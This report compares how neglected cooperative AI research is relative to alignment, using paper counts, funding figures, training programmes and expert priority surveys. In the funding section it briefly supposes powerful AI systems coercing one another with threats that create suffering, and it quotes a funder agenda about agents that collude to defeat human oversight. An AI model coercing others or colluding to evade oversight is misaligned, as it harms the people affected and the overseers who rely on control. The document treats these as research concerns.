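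The conference data omit some important work on cooperative AI. The field's first gathering was a workshop, and the Cooperative AI Foundation published its main survey of multi-agent risks as a report. The data also omit alignment work. They contain only nine papers on AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its users) and five on model organisms, although safety organisations are active in both areas. Both fields rely on informal publication, so these omissions probably don't bias the comparison strongly towards either.

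A count that leaves out specialist venues misses more of cooperative AI than of alignment. Research on negotiation, auctions and groups of self-interested agents has had its own outlets for decades, including economics journals and conferences such as AAMAS (autonomous agents and multi-agent systems) and EC (economics and computation). A researcher who proves a theorem about when two agents can trust each other's commitments may never consider submitting it to ICML. Alignment is a younger subject that developed largely alongside modern machine learning, and it has no comparable set of older conferences. However, leaving out the specialist venues also excludes a lot of work that has no bearing on advanced AI systems.

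The labels can also obscure cooperative AI work. Melting Pot, the set of tests by Leibo and colleagues, appeared at ICML in 2021, so it is among the 55,794 papers. Its abstract mentions social dilemmas, reciprocity and resource sharing, but not safety, risk or harm. A model that reads only the title and abstract could easily label it as general capabilities. Papers labeled as safety get only one topic each, so a study of how one AI agent manipulates another might count as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

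Other ways of collecting papers would also miss Melting Pot. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) defined the field more broadly and classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers as safety and reliability research. For most institutions, however, they kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "transformer" or "foundation model". Melting Pot contains none of these terms there, so this filter would have excluded it before the papers were classified.

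*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* uses citations to find papers. It started with about 350 known safety papers and gathered some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then picked out and read those that were really about safety, which produced a database of close to 4,000 papers. The paper acknowledges that this database leans towards the papers it started from. A paper about bargaining between agents that cites mostly game theory would have little chance of being included.

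Counts also miss alignment papers because of how they are labelled, possibly in larger numbers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began as alignment research and is now a standard way to build a chatbot. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Many of the recent papers don't mention safety, so a classifier may well put them under capabilities. A good share of them are still alignment research by the definition used here, as is the work of the companies' post-training teams.

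These errors cancel out only if they are the same size relative to each field. The model placed 53,466 papers outside AI safety. If one in a thousand of those were about cooperation in mixed-motive settings, the 45 multi-agent papers would become 98, and the ratio of alignment training and oversight papers to multi-agent papers would fall from 14 to about 6. To bring it back to 14, the model would also have to have missed about 730 alignment papers, or one in 73 of those it placed outside safety. That is plausible, given how common RLHF has become. But the specialist venues add many papers on cooperation and few on alignment, so the true ratio is more likely to be below 14 than above it.

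These counts don't measure how useful the papers are. The person who built the Claude database, a former quantitative trader new to AI safety, judged that most of its papers were not substantive and that academics often write them to build a reputation. This is a newcomer's impression, but if weak papers are more common in a crowded and fashionable area, alignment's lead in useful results is smaller than its lead in papers. Cooperative AI may have the same problem, since a new game and a slightly higher score are often enough to get a paper published in multi-agent learning.

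## Funding and training places

The gap in money looks wider than the gap in people or papers. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the main funder devoted to cooperative AI, spent £1.73 million (about $2.2 million) in 2024. That year Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety, committed about 76 times as much, $168 million, to technical safety, security and AI safety field-building. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Coefficient's figure covers more than alignment and cooperative AI has other sources of money. Both sides have since grown fast, and new programmes on multi-agent safety have made the gap harder to measure.

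### The foundation's money and grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation's original $15 million commitment came from a Swiss non-profit then called the Center on Emerging Risk Research (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021). The non-profit became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million in assets (EA Forum, *Polaris Ventures*, 2023). It is now called Macroscopic Ventures.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's income was £2.42 million in 2022, £1.97 million in 2023 and £2.37 million in 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. Its spending rose from £91,510 in 2022 to £2.35 million in 2023, then fell to £1.73 million in 2024. The foundation lists 11 staff, including a research director and three research analysts. Most of the others run its grants, events, policy work and communications.

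The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists 12 research grants, and its update (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) adds five. The 17 grants range from £10,000 for a student project at University College London to $500,000 each for labs at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The median grant is €172,000, to the University of Bonn. The table converts other currencies to US dollars at £1 = $1.27, €1 = $1.08 and 10 Swedish kronor = $1.

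| Year the grant began | Number listed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | $0.71 million |
| 2022 | 0 | $0 |
| 2023 | 5 | $0.91 million |
| 2024 | 7 | $1.88 million |
| 2025 | 3, with four more not yet listed in July | $0.20 million |
| All | 17 | $3.7 million |

These are the years projects began, which aren't always the years the foundation approved them. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, puts new awards in 2024 at £657,000, less than half the value of the grants that began that year.

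How much research does $3.7 million buy? The foundation's Oxford grant gives a rough price. It paid £166,370 between 2021 and 2023 so that a new lab could hire its first postdoctoral researcher. If that covered two years, one researcher-year cost about $106,000. Projects with higher salaries, university overheads or large computing bills cost more, so a range of $100,000 to $150,000 seems reasonable:

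$3.7 million ÷ $150,000 ≈ 25 researcher-years

$3.7 million ÷ $100,000 = 37 researcher-years

If each grant is spread evenly over the years it covers, about $1.3 million falls in 2024, more than in any other year. That would pay for 8 to 13 full-time researchers. Arb Research estimated that the narrow field had 20 to 25, so the foundation may have been funding about half of them. The overlap between the researchers it funded and those Arb Research counted is uncertain, because many grant holders are professors whom a review of AI safety could easily miss. The figure of 8 to 13 also treats all the money as funding for research time, although one grant of $134,175 paid for a contest.

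### Why the first donor cares about cooperation

According to the EA Forum, Macroscopic aims to reduce existential risks from conflict (for instance through cooperative AI), prevent catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improve the welfare of AI systems. The donor came out of the same small community as the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose main concern is suffering on an enormous scale. People in that community call such outcomes s-risks, and many consider the worst ones worse than human extinction.

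Conflict between AI systems could lead to great suffering through threats. Suppose two very powerful systems serve different owners and want the same resources. One threatens to do something that the other's owner would find unbearable unless the other system concedes. If it refuses, the first may carry out the threat so that its next one will be believed. If the threat involves creating suffering, the result could be terrible even though both systems did what their owners wanted. Some people who share this worry would still rather work on alignment than on cooperation, partly because a well-aligned AI might itself help to solve the coordination problem. They would choose alignment methods whose failures would be less horrible.

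The foundation's grants reflect this concern. It tries not to strengthen skills that help agents threaten each other as much as they help them cooperate, because an agent that can commit to a fair deal can also commit to a threat. One grant went to Uppsala University for work on measuring how well AI systems can coerce others. Another went to the Center on Long-Term Risk to study how a model might develop goals such as spite, a wish for others to do badly.

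### Depending on one donor

Donations supplied more than 99% of the foundation's income from 2022 to 2024. The donor has also kept a close connection to the board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) shows that Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of Macroscopic, resigned as a trustee on 6 June 2025 and that Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, joined the same day. The other trustees include researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the donor doesn't hold a majority on the board.

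Macroscopic also funds the field directly. When the Cooperative AI Foundation gave its first $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon, Macroscopic added $3 million, according to the foundation's *Announcements*. That gift is nearly as large as all 17 listed grants combined. Eight of the 11 people whom McAleese labelled as working on multi-agent alignment were in Conitzer's group, so even that small headcount depends a good deal on one donor.

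If Macroscopic changed its mind, the field could shrink within a few years, and researchers who depend on its funding have a reason to choose topics it likes. Macroscopic also invested in Anthropic's early funding rounds, so its giving could rise and fall with the value of AI companies. On the other hand, one enthusiastic donor can commit money for years to a subject that others find obscure.

The donor's budget is growing for now. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 and projects $100 million for 2026. The 2026 figure probably overstates its AI safety grants, because Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes up to $100 million a year in grants and investments combined, with animal welfare among the causes. Even so, if a tenth of the $100 million went to cooperative AI, that would be more than four times what the foundation spent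 in 2024.

### Money for alignment

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled to $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, the alignment organisation formerly called Sequent. That is more than ten times the Cooperative AI Foundation's founding commitment and about 43 times the combined value of the foundation's 17 listed grants. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved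 that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

Governments and companies add smaller sums. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and raised the total to £27 million when it announced the first 60 grants. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports scientific research. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the same project (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). FAR.AI, a safety research group, secured over $30 million from several funders in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). That is twice what the Cooperative AI Foundation started with.

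The rows in the funder bulletin add up to roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. According to the bulletin, many entries are best guesses, and some money appears twice when one funder gives to another. The totals include policy, security and training but leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which probably favours alignment even more.

### Calls for multi-agent research

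Several funders now mention multi-agent risks. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) devotes half of its third and final research section to them. It calls for research on how to measure traits that appear mainly when agents interact, such as coerciveness, and how to detect agents that collude to defeat human oversight. The rest of the agenda is mostly about misalignment, evaluation and supervising systems that outperform people. It sets aside no separate funding for multi-agent work, so those proposals compete with proposals on the other topics.

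The clearest earmarked funding is the June 2026 joint call, worth up to $10 million, from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind writes in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that it has spent the past decade on individual models and that most safety evaluations still test models in isolation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers grants in two sizes, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, each for one or two years, with decisions due in autumn 2026.

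If the partners spend the full amount, it will fund 67 to 100 researcher-years at the earlier cost range. Over two years, that is 33 to 50 full-time people, more than Arb Research found in the whole narrow field. The real number will be lower because the call emphasizes realistic test environments where many of the latest AI agents interact for long periods, which require spending on engineers and computing power.

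Not all of it will be cooperative AI, either. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners exclude the alignment of individual agents, AI that helps people cooperate with one another, and simple game-theory experiments that nobody has a credible plan to extend to realistic agents. An earlier foundation grant of $213,707 to Harvard, for tools to support negotiators in humanitarian crises, would probably not qualify.

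ARIA's own programme, *Scaling Trust*, is much larger, with nearly £50 million (about $64 million) to help AI agents negotiate, make agreements and check each other's claims securely. It will pay for open-source tools, basic research and an "Arena" where teams compete for a multi-million-pound prize pool. ARIA expects the Arena to open in early 2027 and also plans three research centres. Individual teams can receive between £100,000 and £3 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

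It is less clear whether this counts as cooperative AI. The subject fits, because secure agreements between agents with different owners are close to the commitment problems that Dafoe and colleagues described. But the first teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* work mostly on cryptography, security and communication protocols. One embeds watermarks in robots' movements, and another supplies manufacturing data. A project on the automatic design of interaction protocols comes closer, but few of the teams study questions such as why two agents reject a fair deal.

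| Funder or call | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £27 million | Alignment |
| Joint call of June 2026 | Up to $10 million | Multi-agent safety |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million over several years | Secure coordination between agents |
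| Cooperative AI Foundation | £1.73 million spent in 2024 | Cooperative AI |

The comparison depends most on whether ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is counted. Without it, Coefficient's expected $1 billion for 2026 is over 80 times the joint call and a year of the foundation's spending combined. Including the whole programme lowers the ratio to about 13 to 1, although this counts several years of ARIA's money as a single year's.

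Small programmes can also disappear quickly. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, invited proposals on preventing collusion and improving coordination between agents. It later announced in its *Request for Proposals* that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the next round.

### Ways into each field

The Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship is the most visible route into cooperative AI. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, or about 6%. The first cohort had 16 fellows. The foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 177 applications for that cohort, which gives an acceptance rate of 9%. Tilli gives 150 applications, but 177 fits the 35% rise in applications that the foundation reported a year later.

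Most of the fourteen fellows were already doctoral students, so the fellowships can't be counted as fourteen new full-time researchers. The standard award covers expenses such as conferences and computing. Only those in the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three people, receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. The main effect of the fellowships may be to draw students who would have done a PhD anyway into cooperative AI.

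AI Safety South Africa also runs a three-month fellowship in Cape Town with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports 10 places and an acceptance rate of around 1%, which implies about a thousand applicants. Mentors came from institutions including Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and MIT.

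Someone interested in alignment has more programmes to choose from. MATS alone takes more than 100 scholars a year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, and LASR Labs and the Anthropic Fellows run similar programmes. MATS is also open to cooperative AI, and the foundation has paid for places there and in the PIBBSS Fellowship, which brings people from other disciplines into AI safety. Tilli and Eddington (2025), in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*, mention two supported scholars who stayed on for the MATS extension. One measured how much power language model agents gain in test environments. The other studied whether models can accurately estimate the reliability of their own answers, to help combine information from several models. That work is useful but has little to do with conflicting interests.

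Some cooperative AI researchers also train in general safety programmes. Three of the 14 fellows in the 2026 cohort mention time at MATS. Another three have supervisors at Oxford or Harvard whom the foundation had already funded. A student without access to one of these few professors may find it easier to enter through a general safety programme and look for a multi-agent project there.

The two dedicated programmes offer a total of 24 places a year, roughly equal to Arb Research's estimate of the number of people working in the narrow field. The 100 or more places at MATS equal about a sixth of McAleese's technical headcount. The cooperative AI programmes therefore train many newcomers for the size of the field, although a three-month fellowship does not make someone an established researcher.

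### Where the money waits for people

Coefficient Giving, alignment's largest funder, writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff's time as the main limit on its impact. According to *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of Coefficient's grant to Resolution is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Even so, Coefficient expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones.

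Cooperative AI seems to have the opposite problem at the junior level, where applicants outnumber places. The foundation rejected 226 applicants for its 2026 fellowship while praising the number of high-quality proposals, and the Cape Town programme rejected roughly 990. It is unclear how many of those people could have done good research. Many probably applied to several programmes, and popular alignment fellowships also reject most of their applicants.

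It is unclear whether more donations would have let the foundation accept more applicants. From 2022 to 2024 it took in £6.76 million and spent £4.17 million, which left about £2.6 million, more than it spent in any single year. It may have set some of this aside for later payments or hiring. But it rejected most applicants while taking in more than it spent, so it may have been short of something other than money, such as experienced researchers with time to supervise. A new donor could fairly easily pay for another 14 fellows, but finding 14 more supervisors who know the subject would take longer.

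## How experts rate the neglect of each field

Few experts have scored cooperative AI for neglect, and no published survey appears to compare directly how far it and alignment fall short of the people and money they need. In 2022 two researchers gave cooperative AI their top mark for neglect, the same mark they gave four areas of alignment. The most detailed survey of research priorities, from 2025, covers importance and tractability but not neglect. Its respondents placed multi-agent research near the top and the areas listed under "cooperative AI" well below the middle.

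### Critch's scores out of ten

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scored ten areas for neglect and for how helpful further work would be in preventing human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Critch posted the scores in November 2020, a month before Dafoe and colleagues' paper, so cooperative AI has no row, but several related areas do. The table below leaves out one area, robustness to changing conditions.

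| Area | Human parties involved | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | None | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | None | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | One | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | One | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | One | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | One | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
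| Fairness | Several | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Several | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Several | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch defines neglect as how little technical progress an area has made compared with how much he thinks it needs. A popular area can therefore score high if its researchers have made little progress, and his scores can't be checked by counting researchers. He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and hardly deferred to other researchers when assigning them.

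Critch thinks problems involving several human parties are somewhat more neglected than problems involving one. His neglect scores for 2020 average 5 for the three areas with several parties and 4 for the four areas with one, and his forecasts for 2030 average 3.7 and 2.3. His scores for helpfulness differ more, averaging 7 and 4.8.

Yet he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, the best-known field that studies several AI systems together, only 2 for helpfulness, because he expected it mainly to help companies run fleets of machines. He also expected the field to keep growing, because agents that train against one another give a learning algorithm a steady supply of new challenges, and he doubted that it would become more "civic-minded". He still gave it 6 for educational value, since people who work on it learn firsthand how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well. He believed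 that most of the extinction risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries would come from this kind of complexity. He considered the problem neglected and thought the busiest related field was mostly working on something else.

Critch would rather have sent people to computational social choice and accountability. He expected that once developers could align powerful systems with individual customers, they would sell them widely, and society would become too fast and complicated for humans to follow. People would then need algorithms to help hold other algorithms to account. Research done in advance would also make regulation easier, because a company can more plausibly call a rule impossible if the technique for obeying it is ten years away rather than one. He described accountability as a very small field that was far behind where he wanted it, so it was neglected both by headcount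 and by his own definition.

He gave a low score to preference learning, which studies how machines can learn what people want, because he thought companies would mostly use it to model customers well enough to sell them products and advertisements. Many alignment researchers would reject that view. He similarly argued that progress in alignment research as a whole would bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave governments less time to agree on treaties.

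One commenter replied with scores for the same ten areas, rating neglect as of 2022. For helpfulness, the commenter gave preference learning 8, against Critch's 1, and computational social choice 3, against his 7. For neglect, the commenter gave computational social choice 2 and accountability 3, against Critch's 5 and 7 for 2020. The commenter's neglect scores reverse Critch's overall pattern, since areas with several human parties average 2 and those with one average 2.8. Two years of progress can't explain much of the difference, because Critch expected accountability to fall only to 5 by 2030. The commenter admitted to making the numbers up on the spot, so they are weak evidence about the areas, but they show how far two people's scores can differ when a score of 5 has no agreed meaning.

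The two agreed more about neglect, where their scores across all ten areas differ by an average of 2 points, than about helpfulness, where they differ by 3. Both gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score for helpfulness and rated agent foundations the most neglected area. Agent foundations is usually counted with alignment, but Critch's definition includes game theory, and one of the three main groups whose work he recommends is Conitzer's, which McAleese counted as multi-agent. Its high neglect score therefore can't be attributed wholly to either field.

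### Marks out of three for cooperative AI

The 2022 guide by Hendrycks and Woodside includes cooperative AI. They scored each area out of three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Multiplying the three scores gives a rough overall score out of 27.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (AI that avoids gaining more power than it needs) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
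| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| AI for defence against cyberattacks | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Detecting unusual events | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Finding hidden behaviour planted in a model | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI to improve political leaders' judgement | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| AI that does moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Robustness to attack | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
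| Making a model's uncertainty clear | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Cooperative AI ranks joint eighth of the twelve areas, almost entirely because of its tractability mark of 1. It would rank joint first if tractability were left out, with 9 out of 9, or if its tractability mark were 2, with a score of 18. Multiplying the marks exaggerates the effect of the low one. Raising it from 1 to 2 doubles the score, but Hendrycks and Woodside never say that an area marked 2 is twice as tractable as an area marked 1.

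They gave the low mark because they found it especially hard to do meaningful research on several agents that each make a long series of decisions. At the time, agents built on language models were not yet common. Researchers can now put such agents in a shared environment and watch them negotiate over many steps, so a mark of 2 seems defensible today. But better models have also made other areas easier to study, so it would be unfair to update the mark for cooperative AI alone.

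The neglectedness marks don't show that cooperative AI is more neglected than alignment. Hendrycks and Woodside give cooperative AI three marks, the most possible, but they give the same to all four areas they list under alignment (power-averseness, honesty, moral decision-making and AI that does moral philosophy). The scale is also too coarse to separate areas with few researchers from areas with none. Cooperative AI got three marks because it had few researchers, power-averseness because it had "just a handful", and AI that does moral philosophy because it had none.

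Transparency, which overlaps heavily with interpretability, is the clearest contrast. It got the lowest neglectedness rating because it already had a large community and a lot of funding. Whether these ratings make alignment look less neglected than cooperative AI therefore depends largely on whether transparency counts as alignment. Counting it as alignment also doubled the ratio of alignment papers to multi-agent papers.

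Some of these ratings are surely out of date. Hendrycks and Woodside predicted that honest AI would soon become less neglected because other machine learning researchers would easily see the point of it. Much more money has gone into alignment since then, so at least some of its areas would probably no longer get the top rating for neglect. Cooperative AI has grown too, but from a smaller base.

### The 2025 survey of 53 specialists

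O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 105 areas of technical research for *Expert Survey* between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, mostly lead authors of papers they had picked as good examples of each area, and found the others through literature searches and advice from specialists. The total includes 45 people they invited later because some subjects had drawn too few answers. About one in ten of those invited (53 people) rated at least one area, and roughly half of these respondents worked at universities.

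Each person chose the subjects they knew and gave two ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for each area within them. For importance, they rated the claim that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated the claim that an extra $10 million or so over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two averages:

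promise = average importance × average tractability

The maximum score is 5 × 5 = 25. The ranking covers the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The table lists all the multi-agent and cooperative AI areas and seven alignment areas, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multi-agent interactions** | | | | |
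| Metrics and evaluations | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 | 7 |
| Security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 | 8 |
| Safety and emergent behaviour | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 | 11 |
| Transparency and communication between agents | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | 16 |
| Detecting and preventing collusion | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 | 17 |
| Network effects and instability | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 | 18 |
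| **Cooperative AI and mechanism design** | | | | |
| Incentives between agents and automated mechanism design | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 11.25 | 56 |
| Human-AI interaction | 3.20 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 11.20 | 57 |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 9.80 | 64 |
| **Alignment** | | | | |
| Model organisms | 4.07 (14) | 3.86 (14) | 15.70 | 22 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 | 32 |
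| Finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 39 |
| Better ways to learn people's preferences | 3.60 (10) | 3.67 (9) | 13.20 | 43 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones step by step | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 | 47 |
| Splitting hard tasks into parts that are easier to reward | 3.22 (9) | 3.13 (8) | 10.07 | 63 |
| Training on ratings given by AI | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 | 69 |

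(Mechanism design is the design of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants to a good result.)

All six areas under multi-agent interactions scored higher than all seven of these alignment areas. The multi-agent areas average 17.5, while the three areas under cooperative AI average 10.8. Whether specialists appear to rate the field highly or poorly therefore depends on whether a reader looks for "multi-agent" or "cooperative AI".

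Neither heading matches cooperative AI as defined here. The description of multi-agent metrics includes measuring how cooperative or spiteful agents are and whether they can resist coercion, which is central to cooperative AI. The sample papers for transparency between agents include *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. On the other hand, human-AI interaction appears under the cooperative heading, although it usually involves one person in charge of one machine. If narrow cooperative AI consists of metrics, transparency between agents, incentives and mechanism design, it averages 14.1, about the same as debate.

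The headings may also have separated practical work from theory. O'Brien and colleagues found that respondents generally preferred tests and monitoring to theoretical research, and several multi-agent areas involve building tests or defences. Mechanism design sounds more abstract, and the five people who rated its importance gave it an average of only 2.8, although its description mentions social choice theory, which Critch rated 7 out of 10 for helpfulness. "Manage conflicts between different values", a more practical version of a similar problem, came tenth with 18.

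The survey's respondents also disagreed with Hendrycks and Woodside, who thought cooperative AI was very important but hard to make progress on. The respondents gave the three areas under cooperative AI an average of 3.6 for tractability, slightly more than the 3.3 for the seven alignment areas, but only 3.0 for importance. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since two years and $10 million could produce a useful theorem about incentives even if the theorem prevented no deaths for a long time.

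### What the survey shows about neglect

An area can be rated as highly promising without being neglected, because respondents might think that an area with thousands of researchers is still important and could still use $10 million well. The tractability question partly accounts for crowding, because it asks what extra money would achieve. A rater who thought an area already had all the money it could use should have given it a low score. But a rater who thought the area was hopelessly difficult would have given the same score, and the results don't show which reason lies behind a low score.

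O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless recommend that funders support multi-agent test environments, and *Expert Survey*, a web summary from their think tank, IAPS, describes multi-agent metrics and monitoring as "currently undercapitalized relative to risk". However, the respondents didn't rate how much money any area had. The most direct evidence of a shortage concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, where five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for talented people. A better argument for multi-agent research would combine the survey with the headcounts. The area has about 2% of the people in technical safety and some of the highest promise scores, so it does look short of researchers. This argument is much weaker for mechanism design, which also has few people but scored poorly.

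Each area had four to seven raters, so one person can change a result a great deal. If one of the four people who rated incentives between agents had answered 5 for importance instead of 3, the average would have risen from 3.0 to 3.5, the promise score from 11.25 to 13.1, and the rank from 56th to 44th. The high scores for multi-agent research are somewhat more reliable because all six areas did well, and multi-agent security was among the five areas on which raters agreed most. But largely the same few people probably rated all six areas, so their scores are closer to one favourable opinion than to six.

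The survey can't be used to check Critch's scores for accountability or fairness. O'Brien and colleagues left the four accountability areas and six fairness areas out of the ranking because too few people rated any of them. The low response could mean that few people work on these subjects, or that the people who do weren't interested in a survey about AI reliability and security.

### Later surveys

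Several groups have asked experts about priorities since then, but none has settled how cooperative AI compares with alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research goals that scientists from many countries agree on, but the contributors disagree about how to rank them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on 272 experts' judgements of how severe different risks are, and does not assess how easy those risks are to reduce.

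A February 2026 poll came closest to asking about neglect. Before a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees rated whether various problems should get more or fewer resources, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, while takeover by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, averaged +0.78. Attendees could also pick up to three kinds of work that most needed a large increase, and 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options.

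This suggests that many of these leaders no longer saw misalignment as the problem most short of resources. But the answers don't show that they would have moved the money to cooperative AI, since technical safety research was a single option and the most popular choices were advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. The average for misaligned AI also combines opposing views. Attendees who expected AI to be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the problem, and the others leaned towards spending less.

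The question was ambiguous. One commenter suspected that some attendees had voted for more spending on every problem, while others had assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem meant less for another. An average near zero could then mean either that a problem had enough money or that its share should stay the same while the whole budget grew. The commenter also thought that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, and that the organisers had given them essays arguing for the topic that ranked highest. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays.

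For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked needs in AI security by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness. They ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems as most important, and a shared online library of security tools and advice as most cost-effective. The library wasn't among the ten most important needs. The study covers only security, but its results are a reason for caution about the other ratings, because the most important problem may not be the one where extra effort achieves most.

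### Raters who work in the fields they rate

Most of these raters had a stake in at least one of the areas they judged. Critch wrote or co-wrote two of the papers he recommends under agent foundations, and says so each time. Hendrycks and Woodside were developing ways to limit the power of AI systems when they gave power-averseness the top mark for neglectedness. Three of the security study's researchers work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Irregular staff helped design the study, in which standards for that kind of testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and reviewers with no financial interest checked the work.

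O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate only what they knew, which kept out guesses by outsiders but meant that a different group judged each subject. People who study multi-agent systems probably consider them more important than the average researcher would, and the same is probably true of people who study debate. This bias would cancel out if it were equally strong in both groups, but nobody can check because the survey was anonymous. Enthusiasm for one's own field can't explain all the ratings, since the people who chose to rate cooperative AI gave its areas low marks for importance, and those who rated methods of supervising advanced AI gave one method, training on ratings given by AI, one of the lowest scores in the survey.

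Specialists are the best people to ask how many others work on their problem and what their field lacks, but they are less well placed to say whether the next researcher should join them or go elsewhere. For a fairer comparison, the same people would need to judge both fields, including some who work in neither. They would also need to answer in definite units, for example by saying how they would divide the next 100 researchers between alignment and cooperative AI.

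## What a headcount says about the value of one more researcher

If cooperative AI and alignment were equally important and tractable, then by a common rule of thumb one more researcher would be about 24 times as valuable in cooperative AI, which has 25 researchers to alignment's 600. Another reasonable assumption about how research progresses reduces that figure to 5, and using the wider count of cooperative AI researchers reduces it to 3. Past work in economics and useful results from alignment could reduce it further. A field's small size still counts in its favour, but the ratio of headcounts is a poor guide to how much.

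### Three factors that multiply

According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the method of judging problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013, at the organisation that is now Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours later presented a quantitative version, which Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had developed in late 2014. Each factor in it is a ratio:

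importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort

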